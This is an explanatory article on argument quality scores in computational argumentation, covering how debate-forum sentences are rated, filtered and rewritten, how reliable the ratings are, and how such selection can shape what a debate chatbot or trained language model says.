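# Argument quality scores: selecting text from online debates, and how the selection shapes what a conversational system says

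## What is an argument quality score, and why do conversational systems need one?

An argument quality score is a number that people or a computer model assign to a piece of argumentative text, usually a sentence or a short paragraph. Such scores come from computational argumentation, a branch of natural language processing that develops programs to find, classify and produce arguments. Depending on the dataset, the score may measure how convincing raters found the text or how well the reasons support the conclusion. In a University of California, Santa Cruz dataset later used by a debating chatbot, it measures how easily a reader can tell what argument a sentence makes without seeing its context.

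People who build conversational systems turn to online debates for their enormous supply of opinion, but most of it is unusable as it stands. Swanson, Ecker and Walker (2015), in *Argument Mining*, collected 109,074 posts on gun control, gay marriage, the death penalty and evolution, and warned that a sentence picked at random is unlikely to be a good argument. Many sentences make no argument at all, and others make one only to a reader who has seen the previous post. In one exchange from their data, a poster claims that guns are no different from cars, and somebody answers that guns were made to kill people, which still makes its point outside the thread. Another reply opens with "No, and no", which is useless to a reader who hasn't seen the question. Rakshit, Bowden and colleagues (2017), in *Debbie, the Debate Bot of the Future*, gave the same reason for filtering forum text before using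 it in their chatbot.

Three gun control sentences from the Santa Cruz data, with the average ratings that crowd workers gave them on a slider from hard (0) to easy to interpret (1), show what the score separates:

| Sentence | Score | What a reader can make of it alone |
|---|---|---|
| "But guns were made specifically to kill people." | 0.94 | A complete point, despite the "But" left over from the thread |
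| "This fear is doing more harm to the gun movement than anything else." | 0.52 | A claim, though the reader has to guess which fear |
| "Sorry but you fail again." | 0.00 | A retort with no argument in it |

A quality filter combines a scoring method with a threshold and removes text that scores below it. Researchers run the filter over a whole corpus and use the remaining text for whatever they build next.

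### The debate sites and their writers

UC Santa Cruz's *Argument Extraction Corpus*, the public release of the scored sentences, draws on the Internet Argument Corpus, an earlier collection from the university, and newer posts from the site CreateDebate. The first version of the Internet Argument Corpus came entirely from 4forums.com, a forum for arguing about American politics. In *Internet Argument Corpus 2.0*, Abbott, Ecker and colleagues enlarged it to 414,453 posts by 3,452 authors, an average of 120 each. They also added 65,368 posts from a second site, ConvinceMe, and a small set of gun control debates from CreateDebate. Users of ConvinceMe and CreateDebate must choose a side when they post, so they label the stance of their own text. Abbott and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of utterances are sarcastic and describe insults as common.

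Spliethöver and Wachsmuth (2020) note in *Argument from Old Man's View*, a study of social bias in debate corpora, that the Internet Argument Corpus has no user information, so nobody can check from the corpus the age or political views of the people who wrote the posts.

*Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?* (Patel, Mukherjee and Mondal, 2022) covers 264,814 comments posted by 14,961 users in CreateDebate's six main forums from 2008 to 2021. In the politics forum, users with more than 2,000 comments made up 0.1% of the 7,686 participants, or perhaps eight people, and wrote 26.5% of the comments. The 88% of users who commented ten times or fewer wrote about 12%. The paper's classifier for personal attacks flagged 31% of all comments, and 55% of those by the heaviest posters in the politics forum. Survey participants agreed with the classifier on 94 of 100 sampled comments, so the estimate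 is probably close.

Debate.org is much better documented. Durmus and Cardie (2019), in *A Corpus for Modeling User and Language Effects in Argumentation*, compiled 78,376 of its debates from 2007 to 2017, along with profiles of 45,348 users that can include age, gender, education, religion and politics. The profiles need caution because users filled them in voluntarily, and Spliethöver and Wachsmuth found more than 200 who gave their age as 118. Still, they allow a rough estimate of users' politics. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, estimated orientation from declared ideology and answers on 48 controversial issues. In their sample of political and economic debates, they classified 42.1% of users as left, 28.5% as right and 2.7% as radical right.

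That skew extends beyond one website. *args.me corpus*, by Ajjour, Wachsmuth and colleagues, describes a collection of 387,740 arguments assembled for args.me, a search engine that answers queries with arguments for and against. The sources are four debate portals and a few speeches from the Canadian Parliament, but 338,620 of the arguments, or 87%, come from Debate.org. The text is all in English, mostly US English according to the corpus's data card, Webis' *args_me*. Researchers also take material from Kialo, a platform where users attach short claims for and against a thesis.

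None of these sites is, or is meant to be, a representative sample of the public, so an imbalance in the filtered text may have existed before anyone scored a sentence. A fair evaluation of a quality filter compares the text before and after filtering.

### Four things "quality" can mean

Swanson and colleagues called their number "argument quality", a name that can lead readers to assume the slider measured more than it did. In *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) surveyed what theorists since Aristotle have meant by a good argument and arrived at 15 dimensions, grouped under three main aspects.

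An argument has high logical quality, or is cogent, if its premises are worth believing, are relevant to the conclusion, and together give enough reason to accept it. Rhetorical quality is the argument's power to persuade an audience, which depends on things like the speaker's credibility and the emotions the text stirs. Dialectical quality is the argument's usefulness in resolving a disagreement. It depends on whether the whole audience could accept the argument as a fair contribution, whether it helps the parties move towards a conclusion, and whether it deals with the expected objections.

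Wachsmuth and colleagues use a short argument against the death penalty to show that an argument can be good in one of these ways but not in another. The argument is that everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and execution violates that right. The reasoning seems sound and the wording is clear. But a reader upset by a particular murder case may reject the premise and so not be persuaded. Another reader may accept the whole argument but think that another consideration, such as deterrence, matters more to the debate.

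Persuasiveness is especially hard to judge from the text alone. Durmus and Cardie tried to predict who would win 1,635 debates on Debate.org, where other users award the points. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 57% of the time. A model that used features of the language reached 60%. One that used facts about the people, such as the debaters' past record and their similarity to the voters, reached 68%, and a model that used both reached 71%. So a persuasiveness score partly depends on the audience. Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models*. Their example is a Kialo argument against censoring the racial slur in *Huckleberry Finn*, on the grounds that the book captured everyday Midwestern speech. They write that the claim is relevant, but that how effective people find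 it may depend heavily on who they are.

The 2017 scheme also includes clarity, as one of five components of rhetorical quality, but defines it slightly differently. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, summarise it as correct, unambiguous language that keeps to the issue, and their raters saw the whole argument with its conclusion or stance. Clarity without context is whether a single sentence can be understood outside its conversation. Grammar seems to matter little. One death penalty sentence in the Santa Cruz data scored 0.97 despite a typo, arguing that we put down dogs that bite humans, "so why no do the same to a human?"

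That sentence is also a weak analogy, but the raters did not have to consider that. The clearest example in the data is "We didn't evolve from apes", which also scored 0.97. Taken as a denial of human evolution, it is false, and it gives no reasons. It is also unclear which side it supports, since defenders of evolution sometimes write the same words to explain that humans do not descend from living apes. But anybody can understand the assertion at a glance, which is what the slider measured. On the same topic, "Creationists have to pretty much reject most of science" scored 0.95. A high score therefore does not show that a sentence is true or well reasoned, and sentences from opposing sides can receive one.

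The wider field has also shifted between these meanings. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025) trace how researchers adopted the logical notions of validity and soundness from argumentation theory, and how dialectical considerations then became the main focus at the expense of logic. Two papers that both report "argument quality" may have measured quite different things, so the first thing to find out about any score is what question the raters answered.

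### From selected text to a system's words

There are two routes from a filtered corpus to what a conversational system says.

One way to use the selected sentences is retrieval. In the simplest version, builders store them in a response pool, and the program answers a user by picking the one that fits best. Rakshit and colleagues' chatbot, Debbie, works this way, and they describe its database of statements as "the source for Debbie's views". Such a system can never output a sentence that scored below the filter's threshold. The filter has less control in retrieval-augmented generation, where a language model writes its own answer from documents that the system fetches for the question. If a filter has removed an argument from those documents, the model may still have learned it elsewhere.

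The other route is training. A language model first learns from a very large body of text (pretraining), and developers then shape how it answers (post-training). A filter can select the text used at either stage. Its effect is harder to trace here, because the model combines what it learns from any one sentence with what it learns from the rest of its training text. An experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues shows that the choice of text can affect a model's responses. They further trained copies of one model, Qwen3-8B, on political text about the same 52,304 topics. One copy was trained on text from Wikipedia and the other on text from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's models. Simulated users then argued with each copy. After statistical adjustment, the Wikipedia version accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often than arguments from right-leaning ones, by 13.1 percentage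 points. In the Grokipedia version, the gap was 1.2 points in the other direction. The experiment varied the source of the text and didn't use a quality score, so it is evidence that the selection of training text can change how a model responds, but it doesn't show how much a quality filter would change it.

Along either route, selection could change three things. The first is the side a system takes. If the sentences that score above the threshold lean towards gun control, a system built on them may lean that way too. The filter can't change the side taken by a system like Debbie, which argues against whatever position the user has chosen.

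Selection can also change the reasons a system gives for a side. Elbouanani and colleagues give an example of two people who oppose the same tax rise, one because it burdens workers and the other because it is state overreach. A vote count would group them together despite their different political views. Researchers in this field call a recurring point within a debate a facet, and both sides can address the same one. For example, supporters and opponents of the death penalty both argue about deterrence. Suppose a corpus holds 100 sentences for the death penalty and 100 against, and a filter keeps 50 of each. The sides remain balanced, but if religious arguments on both sides tend to depend on the surrounding conversation, and the filter drops them all, a system that draws on the remaining sentences will debate the death penalty without any religious arguments.

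The third is style. Forum users tease, swear, ask rhetorical questions and answer in fragments, and raters give much of this writing low scores when they see it without the surrounding conversation. A system that learns only from the remaining text would presumably speak in self-contained assertions, whatever side it took or reasons it gave.

### Threshold, precision and recall

The strength of these effects depends partly on where users set the filter's threshold. In setting it, they trade precision (the share of kept items that are good) against recall (the share of good items that the filter keeps).

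For example, an imperfect model might score 1,000 forum sentences about the death penalty, of which 200 are clear arguments. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter keeps 250 sentences, 150 of them clear, so precision is 60% (150/250) and recall is 75% (150/200). With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps only 80 sentences, 72 of them clear. Precision rises to 90%, so users see a smaller share of unclear sentences, but recall falls to 36% because the filter discards 128 of the 200 clear arguments.

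Precision is easy to check by reading a sample of what the filter kept, but checking recall requires reading what it discarded. Swanson and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to measure their filter's recall, but they do not consider this a serious problem. They wanted good examples to summarise, and they reasoned that the filter was unlikely to miss an important facet because people repeat the same points over thousands of posts. They also doubted that a debate has a fixed list of facets to measure recall against.

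The argument from repetition works well for the common points in a debate. It is much weaker for points that only a few people make, or that people usually make in the middle of an exchange, where the sentence depends on what came before. On a forum where a handful of users write a quarter of the comments, how often a point recurs also depends partly on who posts the most. Even measuring recall would not show whether a filter had removed a point entirely. If 20 of the 200 clear sentences concern wrongful convictions, a filter can drop all 20, keep the other 180, and still have a recall of 90%.

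## How is a sentence rated for being understandable without its context?

Swanson and colleagues scored forum sentences in two stages. Crowd workers rated a sample of 5,374 sentences, and a statistical model then learned from those ratings to predict a score for any other sentence. Which sentences the resulting filter keeps or drops therefore depends on how the workers rated the sample.

### The rating task

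The researchers deliberately picked sentences containing "but", "if", "so" or "first", because they suspected that people in a debate mark their better arguments with connecting words like these. They also included a group of sentences with none of the four. About three quarters of the rated sentences contain one of the four words. Roughly half of the sample came from the opening of a post and half from further down.

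Before collecting ratings on gun control and gay marriage, the researchers dropped sentences shorter than four words, which removed 8 to 9% of the sentences. After seeing the ratings for those two topics, they added a stricter filter for the death penalty and evolution. Each sentence also had to contain at least one word that appears in posts about its topic more often than chance would predict. Together the two filters removed 40% of the death penalty sentences and 87% of the evolution sentences.

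The raters worked through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to pass a qualifying test and live in the United States, Canada, Australia or Great Britain. Each page showed 20 sentences and their debate topic, such as the death penalty, but not the surrounding thread. Seven people rated each sentence. Each rater first ticked a box if the sentence expressed an argument, then set the slider from hard (0) to easy (1).

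The box and the slider were meant to be separate questions, but raters could not tell a sentence with no argument from one whose argument was hard to make out. For example, "There's a huge difference" might be an empty remark, or it might sum up a careful comparison in the post above, and nobody can tell which from the sentence alone. Swanson and colleagues therefore counted every unticked box as a zero on the slider.

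That rule uses one number for two judgements, whether a sentence makes an argument and how easy it is to understand. "First, I AIN'T your honey" is easy to understand, but it scored 0.00 because it makes no argument. "There's a huge difference" also scored 0.00, though it may have been part of a real argument in its thread. Scores in the middle of the scale are ambiguous too. If four of the seven raters tick the box and set the slider to 0.7, and the other three leave the box empty, the average is 0.4. A sentence that all seven recognise as an argument but find fairly hard to follow can also average 0.4. A filter therefore can't distinguish disagreement about whether a sentence is an argument from agreement that it is hard to follow.

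### How far the raters agreed

Swanson and colleagues measured agreement on the slider with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in the ratings comes from real differences between the sentences rather than from differences between raters and noise. A value of 1 means everybody gives a sentence the same rating, while a value near 0 means one person's rating of a sentence is almost no help in predicting another's. The coefficient was 0.46 for gay marriage, 0.45 for gun control, 0.40 for the death penalty and 0.35 for evolution.

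Those numbers are modest, but the final score is an average over seven raters, which is more reliable than a single rating. If the numbers describe how well two individual raters agree, as the procedure suggests, the standard formula for averaged ratings (Spearman-Brown) puts the reliability of the seven-person average at about 0.79 to 0.86. Another seven similar workers would probably rank the sentences in much the same order, although individual sentences could still change position considerably.

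The researchers threw out the ratings of any worker whose average agreement with the others was not positive. This removes people who click at random, but it would also remove a careful reader who is used to a different way of arguing. Readers can't tell from the published scores how often that happened.

### Do people mark their better arguments?

The sampling is based on what Swanson and colleagues call the implicit markup hypothesis, the idea that writers leave clues to where their arguments are. For example, "if" often introduces a condition and its consequence, and "but" often introduces a rebuttal. The researchers tested this by comparing average scores. Sentences with "if" scored 0.11 higher than sentences with no connecting word, and those with "but" or "so" scored 0.04 higher. "First" made no significant difference.

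They also expected the opening sentence of a reply to score well, since that is where people answer the previous poster. Opening sentences scored 0.03 lower than the rest on average. In the death penalty debates, however, they scored higher, averaging 0.64 against 0.61 for the rest, so this small effect may not carry over to other topics.

The effect of "if" is fairly large, about half the typical distance between a sentence's score and the average. But with only the connecting words, the researchers' model predicted scores barely better than guessing the average every time, and on the death penalty it did worse than guessing the average. The hypothesis therefore holds on average but is little help in picking out individual sentences.

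### Predicting the score of a new sentence

The full model used 23,345 measurements, or features, of each sentence. Some are simple counts, such as the number of words, or the number of pronouns like "this", "that" and "it", which often refer to something outside the sentence. (A cruder filter can drop any sentence that opens with a pronoun.) An existing tool called Speciteller estimated how specific each sentence is. Other features record the sentence's words and word pairs, the order of its parts of speech, and the structure of its grammatical tree.

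The researchers fitted a function from these features to the average human rating, using three quarters of the sentences on each topic, and tested it on the remaining quarter. They report the results as R² and as a relative error:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) ÷ (the squared errors from always guessing the average, added up)

Relative error = √(1 − R²)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than guessing the average. The relative error is √(1 − R²), so 1 is as bad as guessing the average, and lower is better. For gun control, R² was 0.466, so the relative error was √0.534, or 0.73, which means the model's typical error was 27% smaller than the error from guessing the average. The table gives results for a support vector machine, the algorithm that usually did best.

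| Topic | Sentences rated | Removed before rating | Average score | Rater agreement | R² | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 1,590 | 8–9% | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Gay marriage | 1,546 | 8–9% | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Death penalty | 986 | 40% | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Evolution | 1,252 | 87% | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

The model works moderately well on two topics but learned almost nothing on the other two, the death penalty and evolution. Swanson and colleagues attribute this to their own filter. Length and topic words were among the best predictors of a sentence's score, and on those two topics the filter had already removed most of the sentences that were short or lacked topic words.

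Their figures mostly support this. The raters agreed less on those two topics, but their seven-person average had a reliability of 0.79, so a good model could still reach an R² far above 0.13. There were fewer sentences to learn from, but in the researchers' own tests most of the improvement came within the first 500 to 750 examples, and both topics had roughly that many. The filter also left sentences with a range of scores. The spread of the human ratings in the test data, found by dividing the model's typical error by its relative error, is 0.23 for both gun control and the death penalty. People still saw large differences in clarity between the remaining death penalty sentences, but the model couldn't detect them. The researchers did not rate unfiltered sentences on these topics, which would have settled the question.

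If they are right, the good results on gun control are less impressive. Sentence length alone gave a relative error of 0.87 on that topic, or an R² of about 0.24, roughly half of what all the features achieved together. On the death penalty and evolution, length alone predicted nothing. Much of the model's accuracy may therefore come from rejecting easy cases, such as short retorts and remarks with no topic words. Once a cruder filter has removed these, the model hardly distinguishes clear arguments from obscure ones.

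Length helps because a longer sentence has more room to name what it is about. But "We didn't evolve from apes" is only five words long, and people rated it 0.97. A model that relies on length will tend to underrate sentences like that and overrate long ones that ramble. The selected text would then probably lose some of the style of forum debates, where people often argue in short, pointed replies. Whether one side of a debate writes more of these replies than the other is a separate question.

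In the evolution model, the feature most strongly tied to the scores was a pair of asterisks at the start of a sentence. One such sentence, "** That works for me", had a human score of 0.00. The asterisks look like a formatting habit of one or a few posters, so a filter that used this feature would give those posters' sentences lower scores because of their punctuation.

Swanson and colleagues argue that the results are better than they appear, because the model is most accurate at the top of the scale, which is the only part they want sentences from. Their argument is strong for gun control, where the typical error fell from 0.17 to 0.11 in the fifth of sentences with the highest predictions. For the death penalty, it fell only from 0.22 to 0.20, and the model was more accurate in the second-highest fifth.

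The scorer also generalizes poorly to new topics. A model trained on gun control did reasonably well on gay marriage, with a relative error of 0.84, but on the death penalty its error was 1.13, worse than guessing. Adding rated death penalty sentences to the training data reduced the error to 0.94. The group fixed parts of the scorer in 2016, but anyone applying such a model to a new debate should first have people rate some sentences from that debate.

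### Repairing a sentence instead of dropping it

A filter can only keep or discard a sentence that depends on its thread, but the sentence can also be rewritten to stand alone. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defined and named this task. A reader must be able to interpret the new sentence without any context, and it must be true in exactly the circumstances in which the original, read in context, was true.

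The second condition, by design, excludes anything the speaker only implied. In one example, Susan asks whether Croatia has ever won the football World Cup, and Jon replies that "their best result" was reaching the 2018 final. A valid rewrite replaces "their" with the Croatian team's name and adds the name of the tournament. It doesn't have to say that Croatia has never won, although that is the answer Jon implied.

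Losing what a sentence implies matters little in an encyclopedia, but in a debate the implied part is often the argument. The reply "But guns were made specifically to kill people" answered someone who had compared guns to cars. A rewriter following the definition would probably delete the "But", since removing leftover connecting words is one of the standard edits. The result would be true in the same circumstances as before, but the comparison with cars would be lost. The edit would also remove the kind of word that Swanson and colleagues looked for as a sign of an argument.

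Choi and colleagues used only Wikipedia, which they chose after a pilot study found it much easier than news or fiction. About 60% of their training sentences needed an edit to be understandable alone, some 30% were fine already, and annotators judged the other 9% impossible to repair. They wrote that social media posts are difficult because they sit in "complex and highly specific social contexts". Dialogue also depends heavily on context. *RSMLP* (2025), a paper on rewriting incomplete turns in conversation, cites an estimate that more than 70% of utterances omit something or refer back to earlier ones.

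People found it hard to rewrite even Wikipedia sentences so that they made sense without their context. Annotators took about four minutes per sentence, and at that rate a sample the size of the Santa Cruz one would take around 360 hours. Two of the researchers checked 100 sentences and judged 78.5% of the human rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 67.5% for the best model, a version of Google's T5.

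The two conditions have since become the usual test for claims that fact-checking systems extract from longer texts. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) require that a claim be understandable alone and keep the meaning it had in context, but they criticise how people apply these requirements. For example, "John Smith supports government regulations" seems understandable alone, and a reader can't tell from the sentence that any context is missing. If he said it on a podcast about electric vehicles and elsewhere opposed regulating health care, a fact-checker could find the health care remarks and wrongly mark the claim false.

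An alternative is to write a version of the claim with as much context as possible, look up evidence for that version and the original, and count the missing context as a problem if the verdicts differ. This works for facts that a search engine can check. It is harder to see how it would work for "we should ban handguns", because there is no verdict to compare.

Adding all the context doesn't work either, because the sentence gets long and starts to assert things the speaker never mentioned. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) therefore also ask for minimality, which means adding only what the sentence needs to stand alone.

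### Two forum replies, filtered and rewritten

The high-scoring death penalty sentence about treating humans like dogs that bite shows why the second condition matters. Raters who saw it without the thread presumably took it as a case for executing murderers. In the thread, one poster had objected to executing a person for kicking a dog. Another replied that such a person must not "contaminate the gene pool any further" and must be put down, then added the sentence about dogs. Unless the second poster was joking, which is hard to rule out on a forum, they were arguing for executing people who kick dogs.

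A filter keeps this sentence word for word. It is easy to understand on its own, but it no longer means what the poster meant. A chatbot with the sentence in its response pool could use it to defend capital punishment in general, which is a more moderate position than the poster took.

A careful rewrite would restore the missing case: "We put down dogs that bite humans, so we should also put down people who kick dogs." That meets both conditions, though few builders would want their chatbot to say it. A careless rewrite might take the missing case from the thread's topic and end with "so we should also execute murderers", which is just as readable but isn't what the poster said. A model could plausibly make this mistake. Choi and colleagues noticed that theirs relied heavily on page titles and sometimes failed to clarify a reference to anything other than the page's main subject.

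The reply "No, and no" is only three words long, too short to reach the raters, so the filter removes it. The previous post had asked the writer to agree that evolution is useless for explaining how we got here, offered to end the discussion if the writer conceded this, and added that evolutionary explanations lack evidence. The first "no" is easy to rewrite as "Evolution is not useless for explaining how humans got here." The second could be a refusal to concede or a denial that the evidence is missing. A rewriter that chooses the denial may attribute a claim about evidence to the writer that the writer never made.

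Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, would drop a sentence like this. It asks a language model whether a group of readers would probably agree on one interpretation, and discards the whole sentence if they would not, even when part of it is clear. So a cautious repair system also filters out sentences that remain ambiguous after the system reads the thread, though these are far fewer than the sentences that look ambiguous without it.

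A question's stance can be misread. "Don't vegan diets lack essential nutrients, though?" implies that they do. In *Extracting Implicitly Asserted Propositions in Argumentation*, Jo, Visser and colleagues (2020) studied how to turn questions from the 2016 US presidential debates, and from Reddit comments on them, into the statements they imply. They wrote 94 rules for doing this, which came closer to human rewrites than their neural models did. In one common pattern, "why isn't X good?" becomes "X is good".

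The Santa Cruz data includes a question of this form, "Why isn't the death penalty constructive?", with a score of 0.52. The pattern turns it into "The death penalty is constructive", a clear statement in favour. That is right if the poster was a supporter challenging an opponent, but if the poster was undecided and asking for an explanation, the rewrite attributes to them a view they didn't express. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot distinguish questions that have the same grammar but opposite meanings. For example, "Would you ...?" can imply that you would or that you wouldn't, and only the context shows which.

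### How well do language models rewrite?

Recent models write fluent sentences, so most of the remaining errors are in what they add or fail to add. Deng, Chen and Vlachos (2025), in *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning*, compared prompted models with T5 on the Wikipedia data. Their main measure, SARI, compares the words a rewrite adds and removes with those that human annotators added and removed. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.37 when simply asked to rewrite the sentence, and 0.50 when the researchers split the job into steps: break the text into small units, find the ambiguous ones, pick the context that explains them, and then rewrite. The largest T5, trained on about 11,000 human examples, scored 0.52.

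These scores are better for ranking systems than for judging how good each one is, because a sentence has many acceptable rewrites and the measure penalises a model for adding correct details that the annotators left out. The failures listed by Deng and colleagues are more informative. In one, the model left "She" at the start of a sentence about a soap opera character, gave the character's name only in a later clause, and added a date that the annotators had not thought necessary. In another, about *The Phantom of the Opera*, it wrote that Christine was obsessed with the Phantom, when in the story he is obsessed with her. Somebody would have to compare the rewritten sentence with the source to notice this mistake.

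In a related check, Metropolitansky and Larson ran Claimify with GPT-4o on answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and 99% of the claims it extracted followed from the source text. On their test of missing context, about 81% of its claims were acceptable, slightly more than for the three rival methods. The other 19% or so could have led a fact-checker to a different verdict or to the wrong evidence. Copilot's answers are tidy expository prose, so forum threads would probably be harder.

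Peer reviews of scientific papers are a closer match, since they are full of criticism aimed at another text. In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) extracted claims from reviewers' comments with three freely available tools. A language model then judged whether each claim could be understood on its own or still contained phrases like "the method" without specifying which method. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tools scored between 0.33 and 0.52. Qwen3-4B, a small model that the researchers chose partly for its cost, scored highest. Stronger models found more of the claims, but the researchers did not report how well those claims could be understood on their own.

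Most of these tests used models that are now well behind the best. Newer models are probably more reliable at working out what "she" or "the method" refers to, but some difficulties will remain because a thread sometimes doesn't make clear what a poster meant by a second "no".

Rewriting can also change how a debate sounds. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked several language models to improve student essays and other short argumentative texts. The models used longer words and often merged sentences. They shortened the essays, made the shortest texts about 40% longer, and gave the English texts a more negative tone. The study excluded dialogue, and "improve this" is a much broader instruction than "make this understandable alone", so a restrained rewrite of a forum post should change less. Even so, a pool of rewritten posts might sound like the model that rewrote them. The *Peerify*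 system goes further and discards rhetorical questions.

Some systems also add to the reasoning. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that maps the structure of an argument. One optional step rewrites each part to stand alone, and another adds premises that the writer left unstated. An added premise can make the logic easier to follow, but it is the model's guess, and a system that later repeats it is giving a reason that nobody in the debate stated.

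A builder who wants both a filter and a rewriter also has to decide which runs first. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, filter both before and after rewriting. Their system picks the central sentences of a news article, rewrites them, and only then judges whether each is worth checking, because a sentence that seemed unimportant may matter once a reader can see what it refers to. Using the rewritten sentences instead of the originals to find evidence improved precision by about one percentage point. The order probably matters more in a forum, because a filter that runs first removes the replies that most need rewriting.

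## How do newer methods score quality, and do raters agree?

The Santa Cruz slider measured whether a reader could follow a sentence. In 2019, researchers at IBM began asking raters whether, leaving aside their own opinion, they would recommend that a friend use an argument "as is" in a speech. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, collected 6,257 short arguments and asked this about each one. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked ten raters about each of 30,497 arguments on 71 topics. Raters could only answer yes or no, because one person's 0.7 on a sliding scale may be another's 0.5.

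Both teams asked people to write new arguments instead of taking them from forums. In the larger dataset, 280 contributors wrote arguments of 35 to 210 characters for and against each topic, and earned extra if raters liked their arguments. Because the arguments weren't written as replies in a thread, missing context is rarely a problem.

Raters favour different text when asked the new question. An argument that payday loans trap people in debt scored 1, while "i think the same as you, they should ban" scored 0.09. An argument for subsidising student loans that had a misspelling and broken grammar scored 0.05, whereas the Santa Cruz raters gave 0.97 to a sentence with a typo. "We didn't evolve from apes", which gives no reasons, would probably also score lower on the new question than on the slider.

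To find out what the scores reflect, three experts rated 100 of the arguments from 1 to 3 on ten of the quality dimensions from the 2017 scheme. The top and bottom fifths differed most in whether the argument helps to settle the issue (by 0.72) and in how persuasive it is (by 0.64). They differed less in clarity.

### From ten votes to one score

The simplest score is the share of raters who said yes. Gretz and colleagues preferred to give some raters more weight than others. They measured each rater's reliability with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce. A rater's reliability is their average kappa with the other raters who judged at least 50 of the same arguments. The weighted average is then:

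score = (reliabilities of the raters who said yes, added up) ÷ (reliabilities of all the raters, added up)

Suppose six of ten raters recommend the argument "School uniforms save parents money". Four of the six have a reliability of 0.05 and two have 0.10, for a total of 0.40. Of the four who say no, two have a reliability of 0.20 and two have 0.10, for a total of 0.60. The weighted score is 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.60) = 0.40, while the plain average is 0.60. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore drop the argument if it used the weighted score but keep it if it used the plain average.

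Gretz and colleagues also tried MACE, an existing statistical method that treats each argument as either good or bad and estimates the probability that it is good. This pushes scores towards 0 or 1, as a simplified version shows. In this version, half of all arguments are good, and each rater independently gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each yes then multiplies the odds that the argument is good by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, and each no divides them by the same amount.

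| Yes votes out of ten | Plain average | Probability that the argument is good |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the average keeps only arguments with at least eight yes votes, while the probability keeps those with as few as six. The real scores differ in the same way. Among pairs of arguments on the same side of a topic, 19.5% have MACE scores more than 0.75 apart, but less than 1% have weighted averages that far apart.

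The simplified version always ranks arguments in the same order as the plain average. The real MACE doesn't, because it also estimates how reliable each rater is. MACE and the weighted average order the two arguments differently in roughly 20% of pairs. *argument quality ranking 30k*, the public release of the data, lists both scores. One argument for abandoning marriage, in favour of something that "incorporates all unions", has a weighted average of 0.85 and a MACE score of 0.30. A filter at 0.5 would keep it if applied to the weighted average but drop it if applied to the MACE score. The scores may differ because several of its yes votes came from people who say yes to almost everything, which MACE treats as weak evidence.

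Neither formula is clearly better. Gretz and colleagues showed new raters 850 pairs on which the two formulas disagreed. Where the raters mostly agreed, their choice matched MACE's 55% of the time. The researchers still leaned towards the weighted average because they wanted a gradual scale rather than a good-or-bad one.

### What a reliability of 0.12 permits

The raters' average reliability, measured by kappa, was only 0.12 for recommending arguments. If each rater recommends 70% of arguments, two raters will agree 58% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 raises that to about 63%. One rater's recommendation therefore barely helps predict another's. The raters also marked which side each argument took, and their average reliability on that task was 0.83.

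Toledo and colleagues, who had found a kappa of 0.10, defended their scores on three grounds. Their raters agreed well about stance (0.69), so they must have been reading the arguments. When other raters compared two arguments side by side, they preferred the one with the higher score 75% of the time. And a neural network could learn to predict the scores, which would be impossible if they were pure noise. These are good reasons to think the scores carry some information, but they don't show that any one argument's score is accurate. The 75% also comes only from pairs that the researchers had chosen to be at least 0.2 apart in score.

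Gretz and colleagues also split the ten votes on each argument into two sets of five and scored each set separately. The two scores correlated at 0.42. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the full ten-person score has a reliability of about 0.59, so roughly 40% of the variation in the scores is noise. The same formula gave about 0.79 to 0.86 for the seven-person slider averages. At a kappa of 0.12, it would take around 30 raters per argument to reach a reliability of 0.8.

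Scores this noisy are good enough to compare large groups of arguments, or to separate the best from the worst. When two arguments' weighted averages were more than 0.75 apart, new raters always preferred the higher-scoring one, excluding pairs on which the raters were too divided. When the averages were within 0.25 of each other, they preferred it only 66% of the time. Whether an argument near a threshold passes depends a lot on which raters happen to score it. If 60% of all possible raters would recommend an argument, ten raters picked at random will give it fewer than five yes votes about one time in six.

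### Comparing two arguments at a time

People seem to find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to judge one alone. Toledo and colleagues showed raters pairs of arguments on the same side of a topic and asked which one most people would prefer. The average kappa was 0.42, compared with 0.10 for single arguments. When the team repeated 500 of the comparisons a few months later, the results correlated at 0.81 with the first round. If raters preferred A to B and B to C, they also preferred A to C in 96.2% of the 892 sets of three arguments that the team could check, compared with the 75% expected from coin flips. The gain over single ratings is partly due to the choice of pairs, since the team had left out those with similar scores.

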